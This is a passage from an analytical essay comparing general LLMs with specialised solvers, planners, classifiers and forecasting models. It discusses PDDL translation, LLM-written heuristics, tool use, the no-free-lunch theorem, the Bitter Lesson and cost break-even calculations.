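Most of the comparisons so far set LLMs against specialised programs, but an LLM can also call such a program or write one. The LLM then deals with the informal part of a problem, and the program does the long, exact work. There are four main ways to divide the work:

| Arrangement | What the LLM receives | What the LLM produces | What the program does | Weak point |
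|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A request in ordinary language | A formal problem | Solves it | The formal problem may not match the request |
| Proposal | A problem, then a list of errors | A candidate plan | Checks it | The LLM may never propose a valid plan |
| Guidance | The rules and some example tasks | Code that suggests where to search or what to do next | Runs the code on every new task | The suggestions may be bad |
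| Agent | A goal, data and tools | Tool calls and new programs | Carries them out | The LLM may choose the wrong tool or method |

### Translating a request for a solver

A video-game tester may want to know whether player 1 can build a pulse tank and still have at least 1,000 units of resources. A planner can look for a way to do this once someone has written the goal in PDDL:

```
(:goal (and (made p1 pulse_tank_type)
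            (<= 1000 (resources p1))))
```

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six LLMs translate written requests into PDDL goals. Employees of their company, Filuta AI, wrote 90 requests for eight domains, and more than half came from people who had never written PDDL. Each LLM received the domain file, a list of objects and one request at a time. For 45 of the requests, no correct PDDL goal existed, for instance because the domain had no predicate for what the employee wanted, and the LLM was supposed to point this out. The six models were right 92% to 96% of the time.

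Each of the six models made four to seven mistakes, so the differences are too small to rank them. All date from 2025, and newer models may do better. The task was also only part of a full translation, because the rules already existed and a program can read the starting position from the game.

The most common mistake was writing a goal for a request that PDDL could not express. This is worse than a refusal, because the planner then searches for a plan to achieve something the tester never asked for, and no error message appears.

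A sound solver guarantees only that its plan solves the formal problem, which may differ from the real task. Suppose the player starts with 200 units and the tester asks for at least 1,000, but the LLM reverses the comparison and writes the goal as "at most 1,000". The goal is then true from the start, so the planner correctly returns an empty plan. Completeness also applies only to the formal problem. If the LLM leaves out an action, the planner may correctly report that no plan exists, even though the real task is easy. For the same reason, people have to check that the formal statement of a theorem in Lean matches the theorem they meant to prove.

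Automatic error checks catch only some of these problems. In *PDDL-ART* (2026), AI models that process both images and text write PDDL from a demonstration of a robot task. Correcting the errors that a program could detect made more of the PDDL valid, but some of the resulting plans were still impossible for the robot to carry out or did not match the demonstration. The system needed a second round of corrections to fix those plans.

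### When the translator solves the problem first

The solver's guarantee also holds only if the solver, rather than the language model, finds the answer. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three open-weight reasoning models to turn problems into programs. The problems included meeting scheduling, logic puzzles and Blocksworld, and the models were prompted to leave the solving to the program.

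Even when asked for a program, the models solved the problem themselves in 85% of their chains of thought. For example, a model asked for a program that finds a free half-hour in several calendars would often find the half-hour itself and then write a program to search for it. Solving the problem this way took up 24% of all reasoning tokens and was mostly wasted effort, because the program usually worked out the answer again.

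Of the programs that ran, 9% copied at least part of the answer from the chain of thought. The worst were 47 programs that simply printed the answer, and so offered no more assurance than the chain of thought did. gpt-oss-120B wrote 40 of these, in Python, for one type of scheduling problem. A test that checks only the output cannot detect the copying when the answer is right. When the answer in the chain of thought was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong too, whereas 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search still found a correct answer.

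Another 37 of those 84 programs printed the same wrong answer as the chain of thought, although they seemed to compute it independently. The most likely reason is that the model's reasoning and its program contained the same misreading of the problem.

Telling the models more firmly not to solve the problem reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Replacing the meeting times in the prompt with placeholders removed 97% of it without lowering accuracy. The program got the actual times only when it ran, so the model had nothing to solve in advance. An LLM did most of the labelling in this study, but it agreed with reference labels in at least 90% of the cases that Amonkar and colleagues checked.

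### Proposing plans to a checker

Subbarao Kambhampati's group thinks translation makes too little use of LLMs. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a loop instead:

1. The LLM receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. Several programs, called critics, check it. One might test whether every action is legal and another whether the plan stays within a budget.
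3. If a critic objects, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt. The feedback can be just "try again", or it can list every error.
4. The LLM writes another plan, and the loop continues until the critics accept one or the rounds run out.

The loop is sound if the critics are, because it outputs only plans that pass the critics' checks. It is complete only if the LLM eventually proposes a valid plan for every solvable problem, which nobody can guarantee. Some critics can check for softer qualities, such as style, and an LLM can serve as one of these critics.

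One argument for the loop is that critics are easier to combine than solvers. If a traveller cares about the budget, the timetable and the variety of sights, writing a separate check for each is simpler than finding one planner that can handle all three. But Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where a suitable solver exists, using it can take orders of magnitude less computation.

When a plan validator checked its plans and gave feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds. It solved 70% of Logistics tasks but only about 10% of tasks in the Mystery version of Blocksworld, which uses misleading names. In a single attempt, it had solved 34% of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 4% of the Mystery ones. At those rates, 15 independent attempts would solve 99.8% and 48%. GPT-4 did worse than that with feedback in both cases, so its failures must have been concentrated on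 certain tasks that the feedback did not help it solve.

The critic has to be reliable. When GPT-4 checked its own answers to graph-colouring problems, in which connected nodes need different colours, it did worse than with no checking, because it rejected correct colourings and then submitted wrong ones. Newer reasoning models check their work far more often, but they still don't guarantee a correct answer, and a user who has an exact checker has little reason to rely on the model's own check.

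### Writing code that guides a planner

A loop calls the LLM several times for every task. Calling it once to write a heuristic for a whole family of tasks can take less compute. A heuristic is an estimate that a planner uses to choose which states to explore first. The planner still generates only legal actions, so a bad heuristic can slow the search but can't make a plan invalid.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave LLMs the rules of a domain, a small and a large example task, and sample heuristics from two other domains. They asked each LLM for 25 heuristics in Python, ran them all on training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. They then tested it on much larger tasks.

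The heuristic that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Blocksworld adds 1 for each block that is in the wrong place, plus 2 for every block on top of it. In the three-block task described earlier, A counts 3, because C sits on it, and B counts 1. The total of 4 is lower than the six steps in the shortest plan, but a heuristic only has to rank states sensibly.

In Spanner, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic assigns a different spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty for any nut without one, which avoids the usual mistake of treating spanners as reusable. It solved 70 of 90 tasks, while each of the traditional heuristics solved 30.

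Unlike a heuristic, a policy chooses the next action directly, without search. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) uses LLMs to write policies as Python programs. If a policy chooses an illegal action, the system picks a random legal one instead, so every plan that reaches the goal is valid. But a policy can run forever without reaching the goal.

The two studies share eight domains, with 90 test tasks in each:

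| Domain | Best traditional heuristic | DeepSeek-R1's heuristic | LLM-written policy | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 44 | 66 | 90 | 61 |
| Childsnack | 29 | 22 | 11 | 35 |
| Floortile | 14 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 33 | 32 | 12 | 67 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 | 90 | 30 |
| Transport | 51 | 59 | 90 | 66 |
| Total (720) | 324 | 373 | 383 | 400 |

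The first column shows the traditional heuristic with the highest total. Both it and DeepSeek-R1's heuristics guided a plain greedy search, whereas LAMA is a complete planner that combines several techniques. DeepSeek-R1's heuristics ran in a slow Python planner built for teaching, which makes their lead over the traditional ones more impressive. The strongest method for learning heuristics from solved tasks was level with them, solving 371 tasks. DeepSeek-R1's heuristics cost about $6 in total.

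DeepSeek-R1 seems to be more useful for writing heuristics than for writing plans. It solved 52% of the tasks with heuristics it had written, compared with 44% when it wrote the plans itself on new tasks of similar size. In the Childsnack domain, however, it solved 73% by writing plans directly and only 24% with its heuristic.

The policies solved either all the tasks in a domain or almost none. They could exploit a simple general strategy where a domain had one, but Sokoban has none. Chen and colleagues also tested two further domains, Ferry and Satellite, where the policies solved all 180 tasks and LAMA solved 157. Over all ten domains, the policies solved 563 tasks and LAMA solved 557. A combined system that used training tasks to choose between the policy and a search solved 630.

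Coverage doesn't measure plan quality. Some of the policies' Transport plans cost up to 100 times as much as LAMA's, partly because the code sometimes took random actions and then undid them. A plan that inefficient could be useless to a delivery company even though it is valid.

A heuristic can also make a planner incomplete. If the heuristic wrongly marks a state as hopeless, the search may discard that state and miss the only solution. Chen and colleagues prevent this by replacing "hopeless" with a large number, so the search tries such states last but never drops them.

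Each of these programs works in only one domain. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had LLMs write heuristics that work on any PDDL problem. Their system starts with one heuristic, has an LLM rewrite it, and tests the result on 100 training tasks. It keeps the most successful versions, including some that are accurate but slow and some that are fast but crude. After 320 rounds, at a cost of about $16 to $33 per run, the best heuristic solved 368 of 720 tasks in domains outside its training set, compared with 352 for the strongest hand-made heuristic. The gain is small, but researchers spent years designing the hand-made ones.

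*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) tests LLM-written heuristics in planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. The heuristics solved slightly more tasks than PANDA, a specialised planner of this kind. But the lead comes from three large tasks that PANDA could not finish preparing in time, and the LLM total includes every task solved by a heuristic from any of five models.

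### When to hand over a long calculation

An LLM can also call a tool in the middle of a task. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tried to measure when this becomes necessary. In their main test, a model had to put a list into a given order by swapping neighbouring items. For example, 3 1 2 becomes 1 3 2 and then 1 2 3. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order always brings the list one step closer to the target order, so the model doesn't need to search and only has to keep track of the list.

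A model's horizon is the number of swaps at which its accuracy falls below 50%. The 12 models tested, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, had horizons between 19 and 31 swaps. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% unaided and 76–94% when they could call a program that finds the solution. The remaining failures came mostly from formatting and copying errors.

For GPT-4o, their fitted formula for a puzzle that needs d swaps is:

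accuracy ≈ e^(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

The first term in the exponent represents a constant error rate, and the second represents errors that become more frequent as the text gets longer. The formula gives an accuracy of 78% for 10 swaps, 50% for 22 and 35% for 30. A user who needs 95% accuracy could rely on GPT-4o for only about two swaps.

Guo and colleagues argue that the horizon reflects a limit of the transformer architecture. Their main evidence is that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions raised its accuracy on long puzzles by only 0.9 percentage points. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning added about one point.

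Results from other models make a ceiling near 31 steps implausible. Under the formula for GPT-4o, fewer than one in ten billion attempts at 200 steps would be free of errors. Yet Corrêa and colleagues found that frontier models working without tools produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5's longest had 1,729. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's design, but if the model is a transformer, the architecture allows far more than 31 steps.

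The two tests are not equivalent, however. GPT-5's longest plan was for an elevator, where the same few actions repeat and a passenger who has arrived needs no further action. In a list of 16 items, every swap changes what later swaps do. The long plans are also successes picked from many attempts, so they don't show how often a model fails at that length. The 2026 models that Koplow and colleagues tested still failed at very long calculations unless they could run code. Accuracy falls with length, at a rate that depends on the model and the task.

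Guo and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort and fine-tuned only one small model. Their tool also solved the exact puzzle being tested, so the gap of more than 50 points is the most a tool could add. In real work, an agent has to find or write the right tool first.

### Agents that choose their own tools

Prediction from tables is an obvious use for an agent, because an LLM that can run code doesn't have to predict the labels itself. It can write a script that holds back some labelled rows, trains boosted trees on the rest and tries several settings. The trees then make the predictions, and the LLM decides which data to use, what to train and how to test it.

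A mistake in those decisions is easy to miss. For example, a script that ignores which hospital each patient came from when it holds back rows for testing will run without errors, but its score will overstate how well the model would do at a hospital it has never seen. GPT-6 Astra's misleading finding in Epoch AI's pilot experiment was a comparable mistake.

*AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on five kinds of spacecraft scheduling. Six LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, ran in the coding tool Claude Code. They could query a simulator of orbits, batteries and data storage and write Python programs. Each had up to two hours per case.

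| Task | Measure | Best conventional method | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share antennas among deep-space missions | Unmet demand, lower is better | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Revisit targets on Earth | Average gap in hours, lower is better | 13.65 | 18.83 |
| Photograph whole regions | Area covered | 3% | 11% |
| Take pairs of images for 3D maps | Targets covered | 0% | 18% |
| Relay signals between ground stations | Time connected | 0% | 7% |

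Wang and colleagues conclude that agents substantially underperform specialised solvers, but this is true only of the first two of their five tasks, which require searching a huge number of schedules. On the other three, the agents did better than the conventional methods, though almost everything failed.

The comparison is uneven, favouring the LLMs in some ways and the specialised methods in others. The best antenna schedules came from an optimisation program that earlier researchers had run for about 20 hours. For the other four tasks, Wang and colleagues wrote two simple methods, didn't tune them carefully and stopped them after about 20 minutes. Each task had only five cases, and most of the LLMs were small or cheap models of late 2025.

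To connect two distant ground stations, most agents looked for a single satellite visible from both, which the Earth's curvature rules out. When they found none, some concluded that the task was impossible. Only one model, Kat Coder Pro, passed the signal from satellite to satellite, and it succeeded in two of five cases.

An agent that uses satellites to photograph a region has to divide it into strips that run along the satellites' paths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a tool for looking up the paths but didn't use it. It laid out strips at random angles and covered none of the region. Wang and colleagues then had it write a plan first and told it to think about how to divide the region. It worked out that the strips should run north to south and covered 8%, but it still didn't look up the paths. The model had the tools and the relevant knowledge in both runs, but it used the knowledge only when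 prompted to plan.

Wang and colleagues later revised the benchmark and renamed it AstroAgentBench. In the new version, the best agents beat the reference solvers on four of seven families of tasks, often with solvers they had written themselves. They did clearly worse than the reference solvers on regional coverage and 3D imaging, two of the tasks where agents had been ahead in the first version. The most likely explanation is that the new reference solvers for those tasks are much better than the simple methods they replaced.

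## What generality gains and costs across the cases

An LLM that can write code can attempt every task covered so far, which no specialised program can do. How well it does against a rival built for the task varies a great deal:

| Task | General model | Specialised rival | Ahead in late 2026 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal planning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Planners such as Scorpion Maidu | About level when any valid plan counts; planners when it must be the shortest | Whether plan length and computing cost matter |
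| Long puzzles and calculations | Sol 5.6, Opus 4.8 | An ordinary program | The program | Whether anyone, including the LLM, can write the steps as code |
| Mathematical proof | OpenAI's and Anthropic's research models | Automatic procedures such as Lean's `omega` | General models, except on routine steps | Whether a checker can test the result |
| Tables | Claude Opus 4.6 without code | TabPFN, tuned trees, tuned neural networks | Specialised models | The number of labelled rows and how informative the column names are |
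| Numerical time series | GPT-5.2 | Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TabPFN | Specialised models | Whether useful text comes with the numbers |
| World events | LLM-based systems such as Cassi's | Statistical models, for events that recur often | LLM-based systems | Whether there are enough past cases to fill a table |
| Graphs | Reasoning models such as gpt-oss-120B | Graph neural networks, exact algorithms | Specialised models on large graphs | The size of the graph and whether the names carry information |

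The tests on tables and graphs used LLMs that newer ones have since replaced, so the specialised models' lead there may be smaller now.

### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

Many rules fit any finite set of examples. The numbers 2, 4, 6 could continue with 8, but a rule that gives 2, 4, 6 and then 100 fits them just as well. A learner's inductive bias makes it more likely to learn some rules than others. Boosted trees are biased towards rules with thresholds in single columns, and graph neural networks can learn only rules that ignore the order in which the edges are listed. An LLM's biases come from its architecture and training text.

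In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that no learner beats any other on average over all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a person who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days, the oatmeal can turn out in eight possible sequences. If the person always predicts "tasty", they make no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one, so on average half their predictions are wrong. Predicting the opposite of the day before gives the same counts, and so does every other method.

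The theorem for classification with two labels is as follows. Suppose there are m possible inputs and a learner A gets the labels of n of them, with n < m. If every way of labelling the m inputs is equally likely, then for every A:

expected error of A on the other m − n inputs = 1/2

The result depends on assuming that all labellings are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible, because known labels then carry no information about unknown ones. They accept a weaker conclusion, that no learner does well on every conceivable problem.

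A single model could still do well on the problems that occur in practice, if those have something in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that what they share is simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of some data x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. For n random bits:

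P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1 − k)

If all labellings are equally likely, the chance that a program can save 20 bits or more is therefore at most 1 in 524,288, so almost none of them have a pattern to learn.

Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on tables and images and measured how much space it took to store each network plus corrections for its errors. For most of the tables, this took much less space than storing the labels directly. They also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for image recognition. The networks learned real patterns, even though neighbouring columns in a table, unlike neighbouring pixels, have no special relationship.

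This explains why one model can be useful for many tasks, but not whether it will match a specialised one. An image network that predicts airline delays better than chance could still be much worse than boosted trees. Simple data isn't always enough either, since Claude failed on the wide synthetic tables even though their patterns were very simple. A learner also has to favour the right kind of simple rule, and with a specialised bias it may need fewer examples to find that rule.

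The theorem applies even to the common advice to set aside some labelled rows, try several models and keep the one that predicts their labels best. Averaged over all labellings, keeping the worst model would do equally well. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) concludes that scientists who prefer the usual method must be assuming something about which problems occur. In practice the assumption seems safe. Goldblum and colleagues found that choosing among many models in this way caused little overfitting, and that the gain in accuracy soon outweighed it.

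### Do general methods win in the end?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that researchers put too much of their own knowledge into their programs. He says this knowledge helps at first, but that general methods overtake it as computing gets cheaper. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern two decades later, with programs that used search and self-play. Speech recognition moved from hand-written knowledge of words and sounds to statistics and then to deep learning, and computer vision researchers stopped using hand-designed features such as edges.

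Several of the cases fit this history. LLMs have caught up with competition planners, and pretrained models now lead the main time-series benchmarks.

But specialised systems also use Sutton's two general methods, search and learning. A classical planner searches, and boosted trees learn from data. Even his own example, the 1997 chess program, could only play chess. His argument therefore favours methods that improve with more computing, whether or not they are LLMs. TabPFN, for example, learned without any text.

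Some results go against Sutton, at least for now. The LLM inside Time-LLM made training far slower without making the forecasts more accurate. LLMs still depend on the order in which a graph's edges are listed, despite far more training than any graph neural network gets. Sutton says researchers should stop building in symmetries, yet he notes that modern vision networks keep "certain kinds of invariances". He could answer that his claim concerns the long run, but that makes it hard to refute and of limited use to someone choosing a model this year.

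A direct test would make both kinds of model larger and track the difference between their errors:

gap(N) = error of the general model at size N − error of the specialised model at size N

The general model's error could fall steadily while its gap with the specialised model stays the same, if both improve equally fast. *The Illusion of Replacement*, an August 2026 review of 186 papers, found no study that had measured this gap for language models.

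### Eight meanings of "replace"

The review covers nine types of data: tables, graphs, time series, images, chemistry, code, knowledge graphs, 3D point clouds and proteins. It separates four abilities that researchers often treat as one. With a graph, they look like this:

- **Describe:** the model can explain that the order of the edges doesn't matter.
- **Preserve:** the text or vectors it receives still contain the information needed to answer.
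- **Compute:** its answer stays the same when someone reorders the edges.
- **Learn:** it can acquire this behaviour from a realistic amount of data.

LLMs describe structure well in all nine areas, according to the review, but the evidence for the other three abilities is much weaker. A model can also compute something it can't describe. It then distinguishes eight senses in which an LLM might replace a specialised model:

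| Sense | Question | The review's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Are its predictions as accurate? | Sometimes, with very few labels |
| Statistical | Does it need as few examples? | Not established |
| Computational | Does it need as little computing? | No |
| Robustness | Does it cope as well with unusual data? | No |
| Structural | Does it use the same regularity, such as indifference to order? | No |
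| Practical | Is it as cheap, fast and well calibrated in use? | No |
| Universal | Does it work on many kinds of task without redesign? | Partly |
| Orchestration | Can it choose and run specialised models? | Yes, increasingly |

The best counterexample in the review comes from chemistry, where a molecule can be written as a string of characters (ethanol is CCO). MoLFormer, a transformer trained on 1.1 billion such strings, beat graph neural networks on several tests of molecular properties without receiving graphs as input. Smaller models of this kind had trouble with rings and branches until researchers added information from the graph. This fits Sutton's argument, but MoLFormer is a domain foundation model, not a general LLM.

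The review finds no evidence that LLMs generally replace specialised models, but this conclusion depends partly on how it defines replacement. If an LLM writes a script that trains boosted trees, the review counts this as orchestration rather than replacement, because the trees make the predictions. That is the right way to study what the LLM itself computes, but a company that only wants the predictions may still feel that the LLM has replaced its data analyst. The conclusion also depends on the review's choice of data types, which excludes planning, mathematical proof and world events, where LLMs have done best.

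At least one piece of the review's evidence is weaker than it claims. The review argues that LLM-based systems ignore the order of a time series because shuffling the series barely changed their forecasts. But in Tan and colleagues' experiments, shuffling clearly raised Time-LLM's error. The finding that removing the LLM made so little difference is better evidence.

One author, Kiyan Rezaee, searched for and selected the papers. To check the screening rule, Rezaee compared its decisions on 240 records with those of an independent rater. They agreed on 76.7%, when chance would have produced 50%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was therefore 0.53, indicating only moderate agreement. Rezaee estimates that the rule wrongly discarded about 6% of the relevant papers. Of the 43 studies that matter most for the conclusions, 88% did not address contamination.

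### Small models trained to label text

Small language models fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples often match or beat much larger ones at sorting texts into fixed categories, even though one might expect LLMs to have their clearest advantage in processing text.

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with BERT and two relatives, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. These small models process a whole text at once and output a probability for every label. The scores below are F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds):

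F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Dataset | Labelled training texts | Best small model, F1 | Best LLM, F1 | Cost per million texts, small model | Cost per million texts, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 94.8% | 96.5% | $33 | $2,120 |
| SST-2 (phrases from film reviews) | 47,144 | 94.4% | 94.4% | $8 | $600 |
| AG News (four news topics) | 120,000 | 94.6% | 91.4% | About $10 | About $440 |
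| DBPedia (14 types of thing) | 560,000 | 99.4% | 98.8% | $7–11 | About $750 |

Claude was the best LLM in every row. It led on film reviews, where the meanings of the two labels, positive and negative, are clear from their names. The line between business and technology news is partly a convention, which a model can learn from 120,000 examples but not from the topic names. The costs exclude labelling, which would be a large expense for anyone who had to pay for it. Both LLMs are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

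The gap was larger when researchers at Walmart classified survey responses into 16 categories. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 96% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa and 83% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is so old that the comparison is weak evidence about current LLMs. The more useful result is that combining the two models raised F1 to 97.5%, at 4.4% of the cost of using GPT-3.5 alone.

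Newer LLMs have lost similar comparisons in information extraction, where a model has to copy specified facts out of a document. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 750 artificial bank cheques. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got all four fields right on 88.9% of the cheques, GPT-5 on 41.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 14.8%. The commercial models' main problem was the date. Claude found 304 correct dates but also gave 686 wrong ones, so although its recall for dates was 99%, its precision was 31% and its F1 only 0.47. The fine-tuned model had learned from 2,998 examples which date to copy. It had a further advantage because a program had generated its training cheques in the same way as the test cheques.

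In *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), Olava Extract, a model trained on legal text, beat five commercial LLMs at extracting terms from real contracts. Its F1 was 0.84 over all fields, and it cost 78–97% less to run. The test had only 24 contracts, so a few unusual ones could change the ranking. Mastercard already uses a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters to extract merchants' names and other details from card transactions. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) reports an F1 of about 97% for this model and examines whether models with as few as 270 million parameters could do the same work.

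### When a specialised model pays for itself

A specialised model costs money to build but is usually cheaper to run. Let F be the cost of building it, and let c_g and c_s be the costs per prediction of the general and the specialised model. After n predictions, the general model has cost c_g × n and the specialised one F + c_s × n. These are equal when:

n = F / (c_g − c_s)

To take invented figures, if a specialised model cost $5,000 to build and $0.00001 per prediction, and a general model cost $0.002 per prediction, the specialised model would become cheaper overall after about 2.5 million predictions.

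As an example with current prices, suppose a company sorts short news items. Each request takes 120 input tokens and 5 output tokens, close to what Claude used on AG News, and F and c_s stay the same. The price of Anthropic's best model is from its *Claude Fable 5.2*, the prices of its cheaper models are from its pricing page, and the price of GPT-5.6 Luna is from a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026).

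| LLM | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per item | Items needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.00116 | 4.3 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.00029 | 18 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $0.000145 | 37 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.00003 | 250 million |

At 100,000 items a day, the specialised model takes about six weeks to break even against Fable 5.2 and almost seven years against Luna. Before OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July 2026, breaking even against Luna would have taken about a year, or 36 million items. Building a specialised model to save money therefore relies on LLM prices not falling much further.

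Reasoning has the opposite effect, because users pay for the tokens in a chain of thought. If Fable 5.2 wrote 500 tokens before each answer, the cost per item would rise to about two cents, and the specialised model would pay off after about 236,000 items. Such a simple task shouldn't need that much reasoning.

The formula leaves out fixed monthly costs such as renting a server. Patel and colleagues include them in an estimate for reading cheques. They assume that a fine-tuned model costs $7,000 more to set up than a service that combines text recognition with GPT-4.1, plus $734 a month for a server, while the service charges $0.003 per cheque. Over a year, the break-even volume is:

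(7,000 + 12 × 734) / (12 × 0.003) ≈ 439,000 cheques a month

Half of the $0.003 pays for text recognition, so even a free LLM would only double this volume. The estimate uses a smaller specialised model than the accurate Qwen model, which Patel and colleagues expected to be too slow on the cheap server. The smaller model got every field right on 46.7% of cheques, compared with 40.7% for the service. At those rates, people would have to correct more than half the cheques with either system, and their wages would probably cost far more than $0.003 per cheque.

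### Sending each series to the cheaper adequate model

A company doesn't have to use the same model for everything. Soni, Das and Guduguntla (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Viability of Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting*, propose a "Complexity Router" that chooses a model for each time series. It computes four properties from the history and sends the series to a foundation model if at least two of these conditions hold:

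- Its variation is spread over many frequencies (spectral entropy of at least 0.24).
- Its standard deviation is at least 22% of its mean.
- Its correlation with the previous season is either at least 0.72 or below 0.50.
- It has almost no trend (a straight line explains less than 5% of the variation).

All other series go to small models trained on the data. Soni and colleagues tested this on 5,089 series, 862 from traffic sensors and the rest from a forecasting competition. They assumed that a foundation model costs 1,000 times as much per forecast as a small one.

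| Forecasts from | MASE, lower is better | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small models only | 1.178 | 1 |
| Foundation models only | 0.989 | 1,000 |
| Router, 30% to foundation models | 0.970 | 301 |

The router saved 70% of the cost and was slightly more accurate. The saving doesn't depend much on the assumed cost ratio. If foundation models were only 100 times as expensive, sending them 30% of the series would still save 69%.

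The accuracy is less certain. Soni and colleagues set the thresholds using these 5,089 series and describe no separate test set. The small models, PatchTST and DLinear, also received no calendar information, which matters a great deal for traffic. XGBoost, which did receive it, had an error of 0.514 on the traffic data, compared with 0.621 for TimesFM-2.5 and 1.165 for DLinear. If the small models had included XGBoost, there might have been much less reason to use a foundation model. Soni and colleagues also acknowledge that foundation models' training data often includes traffic data.

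### Speed, calibration and upkeep

In the same study, XGBoost took 0.18 milliseconds per forecast on an ordinary processor, while TimesFM-2.5 took 283 milliseconds on a graphics chip. That delay rules out TimesFM for a system that has to bid for advertising space within a few milliseconds, but it hardly matters for a daily sales forecast. The difference also depends on how many forecasts run at once. Amazon's researchers report a speed for Chronos-2 on 100 series that is about 30 times the rate Soni and colleagues measured for TimesFM-2.5.

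Small text models aren't always faster than LLMs. Valdes Gonzalez found that they usually answered within 0.1 to 0.2 seconds on short texts, while the LLMs took 0.3 to 1.4 seconds. On the longer IMDB reviews, however, RoBERTa typically took 0.62 seconds and GPT-4o 0.34. RoBERTa was running on two processor cores, and would probably have been faster than GPT-4o on better hardware.

A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Valdes Gonzalez argues that a small model is easier to calibrate, because its owner can see the probability of every label and correct it using labelled data. LLM services often return only the label, or a score that isn't comparable between versions. With calibrated probabilities, a company could let the small model handle the texts it is sure about and send the rest to an LLM or a person. But Valdes Gonzalez did not measure any model's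 calibration.

Someone also has to maintain a specialised model. Soni and colleagues give the example of a retailer with 100,000 products. Training and checking a separate XGBoost model for each product would be too expensive, while one foundation model can forecast them all. The example exaggerates the difference, since a single XGBoost model can also learn from many series, and in their own experiments they gave it the identity of each series as an input. New products, which have little sales history, are a stronger argument for foundation models. With only 48 hours of traffic data, XGBoost could not use the value from the same hour a week earlier, while TimesFM still predicted the two daily peaks, at least for the one sensor they show.

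When conditions change, the owner of an XGBoost model can retrain it every night on the latest data. A foundation model used zero-shot can adapt only to its recent input. In one series of electrical transformer temperatures, TimesFM 2.0 predicted that a brief dip would last, while XGBoost, trained on about two years of data, predicted a return to normal. The provider of a commercial LLM service decides when to update the model, so it can also change without any action by its users.

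Specialised models can fail badly on data unlike their training examples. Patel and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on 400 Indian cheques, which had different banks and date formats. The F1 of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters fell from 0.98 to 0.59, and it gave the date of every cheque as 06/05/2024. All its training cheques were from 2024, so it had apparently never had to read the year. Without the Indian cheques, this fault would have been easy to miss, because the original test cheques came from the same generator as the training cheques. They did not test GPT-5 or Claude on the Indian cheques, so it isn't known how much better a general model would have done.
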